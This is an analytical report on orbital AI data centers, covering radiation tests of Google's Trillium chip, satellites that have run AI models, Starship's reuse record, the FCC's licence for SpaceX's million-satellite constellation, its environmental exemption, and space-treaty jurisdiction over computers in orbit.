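Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium, one of Google's AI chips, and the AMD server that controls it in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the memory stacks beside it. The chip needed its main heat sink to run at full power, so the team aimed the beam from below, through the chassis, a second heat sink and the circuit board. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models.

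Google estimates that chips in the planned sun-synchronous orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, would receive 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. The memory was the most sensitive part and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team gave a single chip and as much as it would receive in a century in that orbit. The team found no permanent failure that it could attribute to the accumulated dose.

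Bit flips and similar errors were more of a problem. Dividing 150 rad a year by the average dose per error gives the expected number of errors per year in orbit.

| Error | Average dose per error | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rad | 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3 a year per chip |
| Server crash caused by its memory | 400 rad | One every 2.7 years |
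| Server crash caused by its processor | 450 rad | One every 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | One every 33 years |

These rates look tolerable for inference. A chip that handles one request a second would give a corrupted answer about once in three million requests, and a language model makes mistakes far more often than that for other reasons.

Training is harder, because an error in any one chip can affect the whole job. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study, but their error rates for Trillium allow a rough estimate. Meta's cluster had a hardware failure every three hours on the ground. At Trillium's rates, a cluster of that size in orbit would have an uncorrectable memory error about every nine minutes. Such errors halted the program in Google's test. The cluster would also produce a wrong result without warning about every four minutes.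 Software can save progress often and repeat suspicious calculations, but both take computing time that the cost models do not include.

A beam also reproduces the radiation in orbit imperfectly. Even at its lowest setting, it delivered 2 rad a minute, so five years' worth of radiation took about six hours. It contained only protons, whereas the cosmic rays in orbit include heavier nuclei that leave much more charge along their path. The result also applies only to Trillium. Chips became less sensitive to radiation as their transistors shrank, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this trend stops beyond the 5-nanometre generation. The newer chips that Nvidia is preparing for SpaceX need their own tests.

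### Computers that have flown

Some of the earlier evidence comes from the International Space Station, where Hewlett Packard Enterprise installed Spaceborne Computer-2 in 2021. The system was built from ordinary commercial parts and relied on software to handle radiation faults. It ran protein-folding models and wildfire detection. Barma and colleagues cite it as proof that such hardware can survive the radiation and temperatures of low orbit. The evidence on radiation is useful, but the station's cabin has air, a cooling system and a crew who can reach a broken part, all of which an unattended satellite lacks.

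China has gone further with free-flying satellites. Its Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 in operation, and Forethought reports that they have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The significance of this depends on the version, since Qwen3 models range from one with under a billion parameters, which can run on a phone, to one with 235 billion, which needs several data-center chips. The run shows that a language model can work on a satellite, but it provides little evidence about power or cooling at the scale of a data center. American regulators do not license the constellation, so they already lack control over part of the AI computing in orbit.

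The closest thing to a data center flown in orbit is Starcloud-1, a 60 kg satellite that Starcloud launched on a SpaceX rocket in November 2025. It carries one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use by the thousand on the ground and that draws up to 700 watts. By December, Starcloud had used it to run Gemma, a small open model from Google, and to train nanoGPT, a very small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The satellite has also analysed radar images.

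At an event on orbital computing in Washington, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, called the chip about 100 times more powerful than any earlier graphics processor in space, according to isstracker.pl's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*. He listed several firsts, including the first model trained in space, and said the company now has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how the chip behaves. That telemetry would be more informative than the firsts, because records of temperatures, error counts and hours at full power would show whether the chip performs as modeled.

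Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) treats the flight as evidence that demanding AI work is feasible in orbit, but leaves open whether long-term operation is economical. The feasibility conclusion is fair for inference, but the training run is weaker evidence than it seems. NanoGPT fits on one chip, so the run did not test the communication between chips that makes large training runs hard in orbit.

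The known flights since then have been smaller. ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026) describes the launch of STERNA, a processor from the Belgian start-up EDGX, on 31 March 2026 aboard a suitcase-sized satellite. The Italian company Planetek launched three small satellites in 2025 to test similar technology. These systems are meant to process data on board an observation satellite so that it can send down results instead of raw images. This is useful, but it doesn't replace work that a data center on Earth would otherwise do.

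Tests of larger computers are behind schedule. Starcloud advertised that its first commercial satellite, Starcloud-2, would be "fully operational in sun-synchronous orbit by 2026", with a cluster of AI chips and permanent storage. SiliconANGLE reports that the launch has moved to 2027 and that the satellite will run both training and inference. Starcloud has also ordered Starlink lasers for its next 25 satellites, which could provide the first evidence of how AI satellites work together.

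SpaceX has not yet flown its AI1 satellite. Notebookcheck dates the first prototypes to early 2027 and volume production to later that year. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would launch a space-adapted version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 AI chips, in the last quarter of 2027, as quoted in OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*. This is later than the prototype date, but the two dates may refer to different hardware. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform it designed with SpaceX for these satellites.

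### Starship's flight record

Starship has made more progress in 2026 than the computers flown in orbit have. It has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had caught several boosters and reused one. The ship had failed on three flights in a row in early 2025, then made two controlled splashdowns.

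SpaceX then introduced a larger, redesigned version. PBS reported that the company did not try to recover either stage on the first flight, and planned for the booster to end in the Gulf of Mexico and the ship in the Indian Ocean. The next flight, in July, released working Starlink satellites on a path that took them back into the atmosphere. The satellites had 20 minutes to make contact by laser and radio, and Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX's engineers downloaded data from every one. Six of the satellites also photographed the ship's heat shield, where SpaceX had painted some tiles white to simulate missing ones.

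Starship's fourteenth flight, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and deployed 26 Starlink satellites. The fifteenth deployed 26 more. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that the ship lifted off on 13 November, spent most of a day in orbit and returned to Texas, where the tower caught it. SpaceX had planned to catch the booster as well, but diverted it to a splashdown in the Gulf.

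This is real progress on the hardest part of the cost case, but orbital data centers need both stages to be reusable. In Forethought's cost model, the booster accounts for $60 million of the build cost and the ship for $30 million. A Starship used only once costs about $475 per kilogram launched. If SpaceX flew each ship ten times but lost every booster, the cost would fall only to about $450 with a payload of 150 tonnes. Reusing only the booster would roughly halve the cost. To match the cost of data centers on the ground, each stage would have to fly about ten times, and no ship had flown twice by the end of the November test.

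Rapid reuse is also a long way off. The last two Starship launches were 46 days apart, and each used a new ship. Even in Forethought's slow scenario, every ship flies again after six days. In its fast scenario, Starship deploys this generation of Starlink satellites in 2026, which has now happened, and reaches rapid reuse by 2027. A second flight of a recovered ship, and the cost of repairing its heat shield between flights, would be much better evidence about that forecast than another successful catch.

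### From one chip to a gigawatt

Starcloud-1's H100 still appears to be the most powerful AI chip flown. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much electricity as 1.4 million H100s, counting only the chips and not the rest of their servers. Even one AI1 satellite would supply its chips with about 170 times as much power as Starcloud-1 does. Nobody could use today's orbital hardware to train the large models that most compute governance proposals are about.

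The gap is similar when measured by weight. Even with its chip at full power, Starcloud-1 supplies less than 12 kilowatts of computing per tonne, while SpaceX lists 70 for AI1. SpaceX's figure implies that AI1 weighs 1.7 to 2.1 tonnes, depending on whether the figure refers to average or peak power. The comparison is a little unfair to Starcloud, because radios, batteries and steering make up a larger share of a small satellite's weight.

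Starlink gives a better idea of what light solar arrays can do. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the panels of a 575 kg Starlink v2 mini produce about 28 kilowatts, or 49 kilowatts per tonne of satellite. SpaceX has therefore mass-produced satellites with a high power-to-weight ratio. But AI1 needs nearly six times the panel area of a v2 mini, and must also carry the chips and a radiator big enough to cool them.

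The radiator is the least tested part of the design. By the corrected formula, a panel at 20°C needs only about 1.2 square metres to shed the heat from one H100, so Starcloud-1's success is weak evidence that AI1's 110-square-metre radiator will work. SpaceX plans to pump liquid through the radiator in duplicate loops, with shielding against debris. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive systems such as heat pipes, which have fewer parts that can break because they need no pump. The space station also uses pumped loops, but astronauts have gone outside to replace failed pumps. If an AI1's cooling system failed, the satellite and all its chips would probably be lost.

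Failure rates will take longer to establish than cooling performance because one satellite isn't enough to measure them. If chips fail at the 9% a year that Forethought assumes, a single chip has a 91% chance of lasting the first year. If the true rate is 30%, the worst case in the Boston Consulting Group's model, the chance is still 70%, so one surviving chip is weak evidence for either rate. With 100 satellites, rates of 5% and 10% would mean about five and ten failures a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 satellites, the difference would be clear, at about 50 failures against 100. Measuring wear over a full life will also take years, because an AI1 launched in early 2027 would not complete five years until 2032. Companies that want large fleets before then will have to order most of the satellites without knowing how long they last.

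Communication is better tested, at least for inference. SpaceX operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, whose laser links carry about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 km. In 2023, NASA's TBIRD mission sent data from low orbit to the ground at 200 gigabits per second, the peak rate Turyshev's model assumes. If each satellite answers requests on its own, it could rely on links like these.

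There is much less evidence that Google's tight cluster, which is meant to make training possible, would work. Google has tested the fast laser link only over a short distance on a laboratory bench. For two satellites 5 km apart, each beam would have to stay within about 5 millimetres of its target. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that commercial laser terminals already point accurately enough for this, and their simulations suggest that the satellites would need little fuel to hold formation. But the 81 satellites would fly much closer together than those of any existing constellation, and the lasers would have to stay locked on while the cluster changed shape twice per orbit.

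## Company plans and the licences they need

An American orbital data center needs federal approvals instead of local permits, mainly from the FCC, which licenses the satellites' radios, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches. The FCC has so far asked little of SpaceX, and the limit on Starship launches is the rule most likely to hold Starmind back. Filings and licences are good evidence of what a company wants and what the law requires of it, but poor evidence that its satellites will work or make money.

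### From white papers to licence applications

The earliest plans were engineering studies. Starcloud argued for orbital data centers in a 2024 white paper, and Google announced its own project, Suncatcher, in November 2025. Companies began applying for licences in 2026. SpaceX applied on 30 January for up to one million satellites. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600, and Starcloud is aiming for 88,000. Starlink, the largest constellation now in orbit, has a little over 10,000.

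Programmes elsewhere are smaller or at an earlier stage. China plans to expand its Three-Body constellation from 12 satellites to 2,800. The European Commission has funded a feasibility study called ASCEND, led by the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. Of the American companies with plans for orbital data centers, only SpaceX had FCC approval by late November, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

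It is easy to apply for a large number of satellites, so the FCC normally sets launch deadlines and requires a bond to discourage companies from reserving radio frequencies they will never use. SpaceX asked to be excused from both, according to the FCC's notice of the application. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called this "speculative warehousing". SpaceX replied that it wasn't hoarding frequencies, because its backup radios would claim no priority over anyone else's. It added that Amazon had launched only 180 of its own 3,236 licensed satellites and was asking for more time. That reply also weakens SpaceX's case, because it shows that a company can hold a licence for far more satellites than it has launched.

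SpaceX also told the FCC that it would start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, partly to measure their effect on the atmosphere. Its May 2026 share prospectus, which includes the warning about its 100-gigawatt target, is probably a better guide to what the company expects than the number of satellites in its application, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

### What the FCC approved

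On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX most of what it asked for. The details below come from the FCC's notice and two accounts of the decision, Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

| | SpaceX's request | The licence |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to one million | Up to one million |
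| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | Six shells between 500 and 1,002 km |
| Radio from satellite to ground | 18.3 to 19.3 GHz | 18.8 to 19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies only |
| Deadlines | None | One satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038, one million by 2040 |
| Disposal of satellites above 600 km | Re-entry, or a move to another orbit | No decision yet on moves to another orbit |

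The narrower limits probably don't restrict SpaceX much. By March it had already offered to use only part of the radio band, and the sample layout it gave the FCC stopped at 1,002 km. The first deadline is also easy to meet, since SpaceX plans to fly prototypes in early 2027.

The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working. If that happens in 2027, the licence will expire in 2042, two years after the deadline for the full million satellites. The government could then set new conditions.

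The rules on radio are stricter. SpaceX has to coordinate with other users of the same frequencies, accept interference from them, and stop any transmission that causes them harmful interference. But the satellites would use these radios only when their laser links failed. The FCC's authority over satellites comes mainly from its control of radio, so its licence for a million computers in orbit depends mainly on these backup radios.

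Mondaq notes that orbital data centers raise questions about how far the FCC's authority extends beyond radio. An executive order has told the Department of Commerce to look at how to regulate new kinds of space activity, and Congress has been trying to pass a broader law for nearly a decade. SpaceX could not avoid the FCC by leaving out the backup radio, because its traffic would still reach the ground through Starlink, which the FCC also licenses. The FCC's authority would be less clear over a company that sent everything to the ground by laser.

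The FCC accepted SpaceX's general plan for limiting debris but put off a decision on one part of it. SpaceX wanted the option of moving old satellites from above 600 km into disposal orbits, or into orbit around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC found the information on these methods insufficient, so SpaceX will need a change to its licence before it launches any satellite that relies on them.

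This could affect most of the fleet, because all 998,240 satellites in SpaceX's sample layout fly at 686 km or higher. SpaceX could avoid the problem by bringing every satellite down into the atmosphere, but if satellites last five years, a fleet of a million would mean about 550 re-entries a day.

The FCC did not assess whether orbital data centers would be profitable, compute efficiently or stay cool, and it required no environmental review. Radar Digital, CircleID and *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* report conditions on radio use, deadlines, disposal and regular reports to the FCC, but none on what the satellites compute or who may use them. This is unsurprising for a radio regulator, and building permits on Earth don't usually cover such things either. For compute governance, the licence is useful mainly because it identifies a responsible company and the government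 can withdraw it.

### Objections from rivals and astronomers

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse the application. The FCC rejected all three petitions.

Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX answered that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It got this figure by treating each ring of satellites as a tube one kilometre wide. The arithmetic is right, but the share of space occupied is a poor measure of collision risk, which depends on how often other objects cross the rings and on what happens when a satellite stops responding. In the sample layout, each of the 44 sun-synchronous rings contains more than 11,000 satellites, which puts neighbours about 4 km apart.

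SpaceX's record is a better argument. By March 2026 it had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience and only one dead satellite in orbit. If one in 10,000 Starmind satellites also died in orbit, a fleet of a million would include about 100 dead ones. These would be much larger than today's Starlinks, and most would be at altitudes where the thin air could take decades or longer to bring them down. According to Radar Digital, the astrophysicist Adam Becker warns that debris could set off a chain of collisions. SpaceX says it is still analysing the risk from satellites it can no longer steer and will do more detailed studies once it has settled the design. This means the FCC approved the maximum size of the fleet before those studies were done.

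Viasat mainly complained about interference, and the FCC largely addressed this. Viasat had assumed that all the satellites would transmit at once, but the licence lets them transmit only as a backup and requires SpaceX to stop if it causes harmful interference. Blue Origin asked only that the licence state that SpaceX had no exclusive right to any orbit, which SpaceX said it had never claimed.

Rivals had reason to expect little sympathy from the FCC. Amazon filed its petition on 6 March, and five days later the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote on X that the company should worry about its own launch deadline, which it was going to miss by roughly 1,000 satellites.

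The astronomers' objection showed that no American regulator controls the harm orbital data centers would do to astronomy. Satellites reflect sunlight into telescopes, and their radiators glow in the infrared. SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which is barely visible even under the darkest skies, and it is working with the National Science Foundation on guidelines for infrared, where no accepted standard exists. These goals are voluntary. The FCC agreed with SpaceX that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency could take them into account.

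### Whether environmental law reaches orbit

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency may still approve a harmful project, but opponents can sue if the study is missing or inadequate.

NEPA had never been much of a burden for satellite companies. The FCC has long presumed that its licences have no significant effect on the environment and has asked for a study only in extraordinary circumstances. In the six months to January 2025, only 51 of 6,452 applications to register antenna towers needed even an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of study.

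Environmental groups wanted the FCC to treat a million satellites differently. *Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026), submitted to the agency on behalf of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, addressed NEPA. Bear is a former general counsel of the White House office that oversees the law. SpaceX replied that even if NEPA applied in space, the FCC and the courts had already dismissed the same concerns about Starlink. The FCC's 2022 decision relied partly on two European Space Agency studies, which found that satellites burning up on re-entry had a negligible effect compared with other human activities. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2024.

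Those findings are weak support for Starmind, which would be about a hundred times the size of today's Starlink. SpaceX acknowledged "current gaps in scientific understanding" of what happens when satellites burn up, and argued for launching gradually and taking measurements. That could work, but only if someone can halt the launches when the measurements show harm. Published accounts of the licence don't mention any condition tying later launches to the results.

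The FCC settled the matter for itself by changing its rules. In August 2025, its *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2025) proposed exempting space operations from NEPA. An unnamed FCC official told Pirate Wires that opponents wanted to trap the whole space economy "under multi-year environmental review". The commissioners voted for the exemption on 30 September 2026, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026). Eight weeks later, the FCC cited the exemption when it approved Starmind.

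The FCC set out its reasoning in a draft published three weeks before the vote. It relied on a 2023 amendment to NEPA that excludes decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The argument goes as follows:

1. The Outer Space Treaty forbids any country to claim sovereignty over space, so orbit is not American territory.
2. The treaty does give the United States jurisdiction over its own satellites, but "jurisdiction" in NEPA means territory.
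3. The direct effect of a licence is on satellites in space. Reflected light and pollution from re-entry are indirect effects, which do not count.

For the last step, the FCC cited an August 2026 appeals court decision about a gas project in Mozambique. The court held that the project's carbon emissions were not enough to bring it under NEPA, even if they indirectly affected the United States.

TechFreedom, a think tank that supports the exemption, also argues that Congress could easily have mentioned space in NEPA if it had wanted the law to apply there. Congress passed the law a few months after the first Moon landing.

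The weakest part of the FCC's case is its claim that the effects would be entirely outside the United States. DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, pointed out that people in the United States would see the satellites and that some would burn up in the air above them. The FCC called the atmospheric effects vague and speculative. But uncertainty about the size of an effect is usually a reason to study it, and doesn't show that the effect is abroad. The Mozambique case is also an imperfect match, since a satellite passing over Texas is a more direct source of light and pollution there than a gas plant in Africa.

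The FCC also gave a reason that does not depend on territory. NEPA covers only projects under substantial federal control, and the FCC said private operators design their own satellites and decide how to dispose of them. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Starmind licence, in which the FCC set the altitudes and withheld approval for one disposal method.

Opponents in the United States and abroad are now looking for ways to overturn the licence, according to Pultarova (2026), in *Pollution and collision risks*. Their record in court is poor. In 2022 the appeals court dismissed Viasat's argument about collisions with Starlink as too speculative to give the company a right to sue, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more freedom in how they apply NEPA. A challenge to Starmind could still raise the newer question of whether light and pollution that reach the United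 States are "entirely outside" it.

The FCC's position concerns one law, which has its own exclusion for effects abroad, so it does not mean that no American law applies in space. But the FCC also cited a general presumption that American laws apply only within the country's territory unless Congress says otherwise. A company could make the same argument about an AI law that did not mention orbit, so legislators who want to cover orbital data centers would be wise to name them in the law.

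### Local votes and launch limits

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes Starmind as a way to "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities". Those limitations are growing. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, published by Political Wire, reported that American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local measure on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. Opponents commonly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A satellite doesn't use grid power or local water, and towns can't vote on it.

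Ground equipment still needs permission, but less than before. The FCC's September draft also exempts ground stations from its environmental reviews, unless their antennas must be registered because of their height or proximity to an airport. In July, the FCC (2026) adopted an overhaul of satellite licensing that removed many other rules but required operators to share satellite location data. The US Chamber of Commerce supports the environmental exemption and stresses that rules on debris, antenna registration and human exposure to radio waves remain (Neal, 2026, *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order*).

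Launch noise and exhaust affect people on the ground, and federal agencies still review launches under NEPA. By May 2026, regulators had approved about 145 Starship launches a year. At 150 tonnes per flight, those launches could carry 10,000 to 13,000 AI1 satellites a year if they carried nothing else. SpaceX would have to start flying at that rate almost immediately to have 100,000 in orbit by 2035.

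To meet its next deadline, SpaceX has to add 400,000 satellites between November 2035 and November 2038, or about 133,000 a year. That would take 1,500 to 1,900 flights a year, more than ten times the number currently approved, not counting flights to replace satellites that wear out. The FCC has therefore licensed a fleet that SpaceX cannot complete on time unless it gets many more launches approved, makes the satellites much lighter, or makes the rocket much larger.

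This gives the federal government more control over orbital data centers than any town has over those on the ground. A developer that loses a local vote can build in another county, but a refusal to allow more launches would hold back the whole fleet. SpaceX could look for launch sites abroad, but as an American company it would still need an FAA licence.

The people most affected by that decision live near the launch sites, so some local opposition would move there. They may also lose some protection, because the FAA proposed in 2026 to waive environmental rules at launch sites. The Center for Space Environmentalism, a campaign group that published *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026), opposes weaker reviews there. If the FAA goes ahead, SpaceX could find it easier to raise the limit on launches.

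## Who has legal authority over a computer in orbit

American agencies license Starmind because SpaceX is an American company that launches from American soil. Another developer could try to arrange its ownership, registration and launch to fall under a more lenient government. Under the space treaties, at least one state should still have authority over any satellite, and usually several have some claim. The treaties do much less to make any of those states regulate AI.

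### What the space treaties provide

The United Nations (2002) collected the treaties in *Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. The main one is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and five of its articles matter most for a computer in orbit:

- Under Article II, no state may claim any part of outer space as its own, by use, by occupation or in any other way.
- Under Article VI, states answer for what their companies do in space as well as for what their governments do. Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".
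- Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage to other countries and their people if it launches the object responsible, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.
- Under Article VIII, the state that has entered an object in its register keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space.
- Under Article XVI, a state can leave the treaty by giving a year's written notice.

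No state has sovereignty over orbit, but a registered satellite is under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, much like a ship on the high seas. That state can apply its laws to the satellite, though a particular law may not apply. The FCC, for example, exempts space operations from environmental review.

The Liability Convention of 1972 calls any state that meets the description in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty a "launching state". A launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was at fault, but it must pay for damage to another satellite only if it was at fault. When there are several launching states, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

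The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to enter each satellite in a national register. If there are several launching states, they must agree on one to be the state of registry. That state reports a few facts to the UN, including the date and place of launch, the orbit and the satellite's "general function". It does not have to report an orbital data center's chips, models or customers.

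### An American company with a foreign satellite

Suppose an American AI developer sets up a subsidiary in a country with few rules on AI. The subsidiary owns a satellite and buys a launch from a third country. The subsidiary's home country registers the satellite, which serves customers around the world.

The permissive state may not be entitled to register the satellite. Only a launching state can be the state of registry, and the permissive state neither launched the satellite nor provided the launch site. It qualifies only if it "procured" the launch, and the convention does not specify whether a state does so when one of its companies buys a launch. If such a purchase doesn't count, the only certain launching state is the country with the launch site. That country would have to register the satellite itself and would then have jurisdiction over it. If both countries count as launching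 states, they can choose which of them registers the satellite and make a separate agreement about jurisdiction.

The American claim to authority in space depends on Article VI, which does not define the "appropriate" state. The permissive state is an obvious candidate because the subsidiary is one of its companies. But if staff in California design the system and send the satellite its commands, the United States can argue that the activity is American too. According to the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, a broad reading of the treaty allows more than one "appropriate" state for a single private activity. Even if the United States lost that argument, it could still act because the parent company is subject to American law on the ground.

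Assuming that the permissive state does register the satellite, authority would be divided as follows.

| Government | Basis for its authority | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive state | Registration and the subsidiary's nationality | Demand records, order the subsidiary to stop a job or shut down the satellite, or withdraw its licence |
| Launch country | Its territory and launch company | Refuse the launch or set conditions for it |
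| United States | The parent company's nationality, and perhaps Article VI | Order the parent to stop the work, or fine it |
| Countries with ground stations | Their territory and radio licences | Inspect or close the stations |
| Countries with customers | Their markets | Set conditions for the service, or ban its sale |
| Countries under the satellite's path | None from overflight | Request consultations if they expect harmful interference with their own space activities |

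The treaties give little indication of which governments would use these powers. The company chose the permissive state because it expected that government to leave it alone. The launch country has strong leverage before the launch but little afterwards, when it remains liable for damage without controlling the satellite. The United States could act through the parent company at any time, but might prefer to protect a national champion.

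The United States could also order the parent to shut the satellite down while the permissive state ordered the subsidiary to keep it running. The treaties have no rule about which order would prevail. The outcome would probably depend on where the operators, the control software and the company's money were.

The permissive state could also leave the Outer Space Treaty. A year after giving notice, it would no longer have a treaty duty to supervise the subsidiary, though it would have to leave the Liability and Registration Conventions separately, with a year's notice for each. The other governments in the table would keep their powers. The launch country would still be liable for the satellite, so it would have good reason to refuse further launches for a company that nobody supervised.

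### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

Several governments have a claim in this example, so orbit is not a legal vacuum. Sharma's JURIST commentary, which argues that it is one, misstates Article VI. Sharma writes that the satellite remains under the supervision of its "Launching State", but the treaty gives that duty to the "appropriate State Party", which may be a state that had no part in the launch. An American company therefore can't be sure of escaping American supervision by launching from abroad.

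A subpoena can also reach the servers, because the parent and the subsidiary both have staff and bank accounts on the ground. Sharma is right that the registering state has no treaty obligation to enforce another country's privacy law. The same limit applies on Earth, where states seldom enforce each other's regulations unless they have agreed to.

In *When Satellites Think for Themselves*, Jason Loring, a lawyer at Jones Walker, imagines an American orbital data center that processes Europeans' personal data, while China and Russia assert that their laws apply whenever it passes overhead. Article VIII does not support such a claim. China could regulate a service sold to people in China, whether or not the satellite ever passed over Chinese territory.

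Loring has a stronger point about responsibility. He describes a satellite for which one company built the hardware, another wrote the AI, a third provided the launch and a fourth operates the system. The satellite was launched from one country and registered in another, and its operator is based in a third. Working out which company should pay for a harmful decision would be slow and expensive. The difficulty, though, is that several laws apply to many parties, not that no law applies.

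Some questions about data remain unsettled. Lupi and de Sá e Frade ask whether processing European residents' data on a satellite registered outside the European Union counts as an international transfer under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. If it does, the operator may need legal safeguards that are poorly suited to automatic processing in orbit.

*In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) concludes that no legal framework governs who owns space data. The paper points out that states are responsible for the objects they launch, but data is not one of those objects. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty protects ownership of a satellite and its parts, including the storage drives but not the information on them.

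Some writers ask whether data on a satellite might belong to the operator, its foreign investors or the states under the satellite's path. Space treaties rule out a claim based only on overflight, and they give investors' governments no jurisdiction. Gulf investors reportedly bought $15 to $17 billion of the $85 billion in shares that SpaceX sold when it went public. They may gain influence over the company, but investing in an American data center on the ground would give them the same influence. No space treaty covers the data itself, but contract and privacy law still bind whichever company holds it.

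### What the treaties leave open

The most important gap is in what "continuing supervision" must include. Article VI requires states to ensure that private activities conform to the Outer Space Treaty, which contains nothing about AI. So a government could argue that it had done its duty by checking a satellite's radio frequencies and its plan for avoiding debris.

American supervision already comes close to that. When the FCC proposed the licensing overhaul that it adopted in July 2026, it wanted to focus on harmful interference, efficient use of radio frequencies, safety in space and foreign ownership, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Seeks Comments on Complete Overhaul of Satellite Space and Earth Station*. Even this limited review was controversial. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026) reports that the leaders of the House Science Committee had asked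 FCC chairman Brendan Carr to postpone the overhaul, and that Carr defended it as within the agency's legal authority. An attempt to add checks on AI models would probably meet more resistance.

The treaties also provide no right to inspect a satellite. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other states, on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice, but it does not cover Earth orbit. A foreign government that suspected the subsidiary of training a dangerous model would have no right under the treaty to examine the hardware, even if its spacecraft could reach the satellite.

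Courts have a similar difficulty, because they can't physically seize a satellite in orbit the way a ship can be detained in port. A court could seize the operator's ground equipment or order the operator to hand over control of the satellite. Such an order works well if the operator has assets in the court's country. If the staff and equipment are all in the permissive state, a foreign court has to rely on that state's help.

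Compensation for harm done by an orbital AI system would be uncertain too. The Liability Convention covers death, injury, damage to health, and loss of or damage to property. If criminals used a model on a satellite to disable a hospital's computers and patients died, the deaths would count as damage, but the convention leaves open whether the satellite "caused" them when only data reached the ground.

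Even in a clear case, such as falling debris, victims depend on their government to present the claim through diplomatic channels. If the two sides can't settle within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, whose decision is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound by it. The convention does not cover a launching state's own nationals. Victims who want to avoid this process can sue in the launching state's courts.

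A government willing to supervise an orbital data center might still lack the ability. Few states employ people who can test an advanced AI model, and the treaty sets no minimum standard of competence for a state that registers satellites. Loring notes that security assessments of an orbital data center would depend on remote analysis and the operator's statements. A small state without specialists would have to rely mostly on what the operator said.

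### Flags of convenience

LaRivee and Petit warn that the skies could become "a tax haven for data". A tax haven has a government and laws, and companies go there because the laws are lenient, so this is a better comparison than a legal vacuum. The equivalent in shipping is a flag of convenience, which means registering a ship in a state because its rules or enforcement are weak.

Governments compete for space companies. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2025) wrote that the FCC would revisit its rules to make America "the regulatory forum of choice for space innovators". A developer that wants light regulation may therefore not need to go abroad.

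Some evidence also suggests that satellite operators shop around among countries. More than 200 satellite systems have permission to serve the United States, and about a quarter of them hold foreign licences, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment on Satellite Market* (2026). The notice ranks the licensing governments by number of systems. Britain and Canada come first, but Gibraltar is sixth, ahead of Japan, and Papua New Guinea is tenth, ahead of Spain. It seems unlikely that all of the operators licensed in Gibraltar or Papua New Guinea started there. But the list doesn't include the operators' reasons for their choices, and it covers radio licences, which can come from a different state than the one that registers the satellite.

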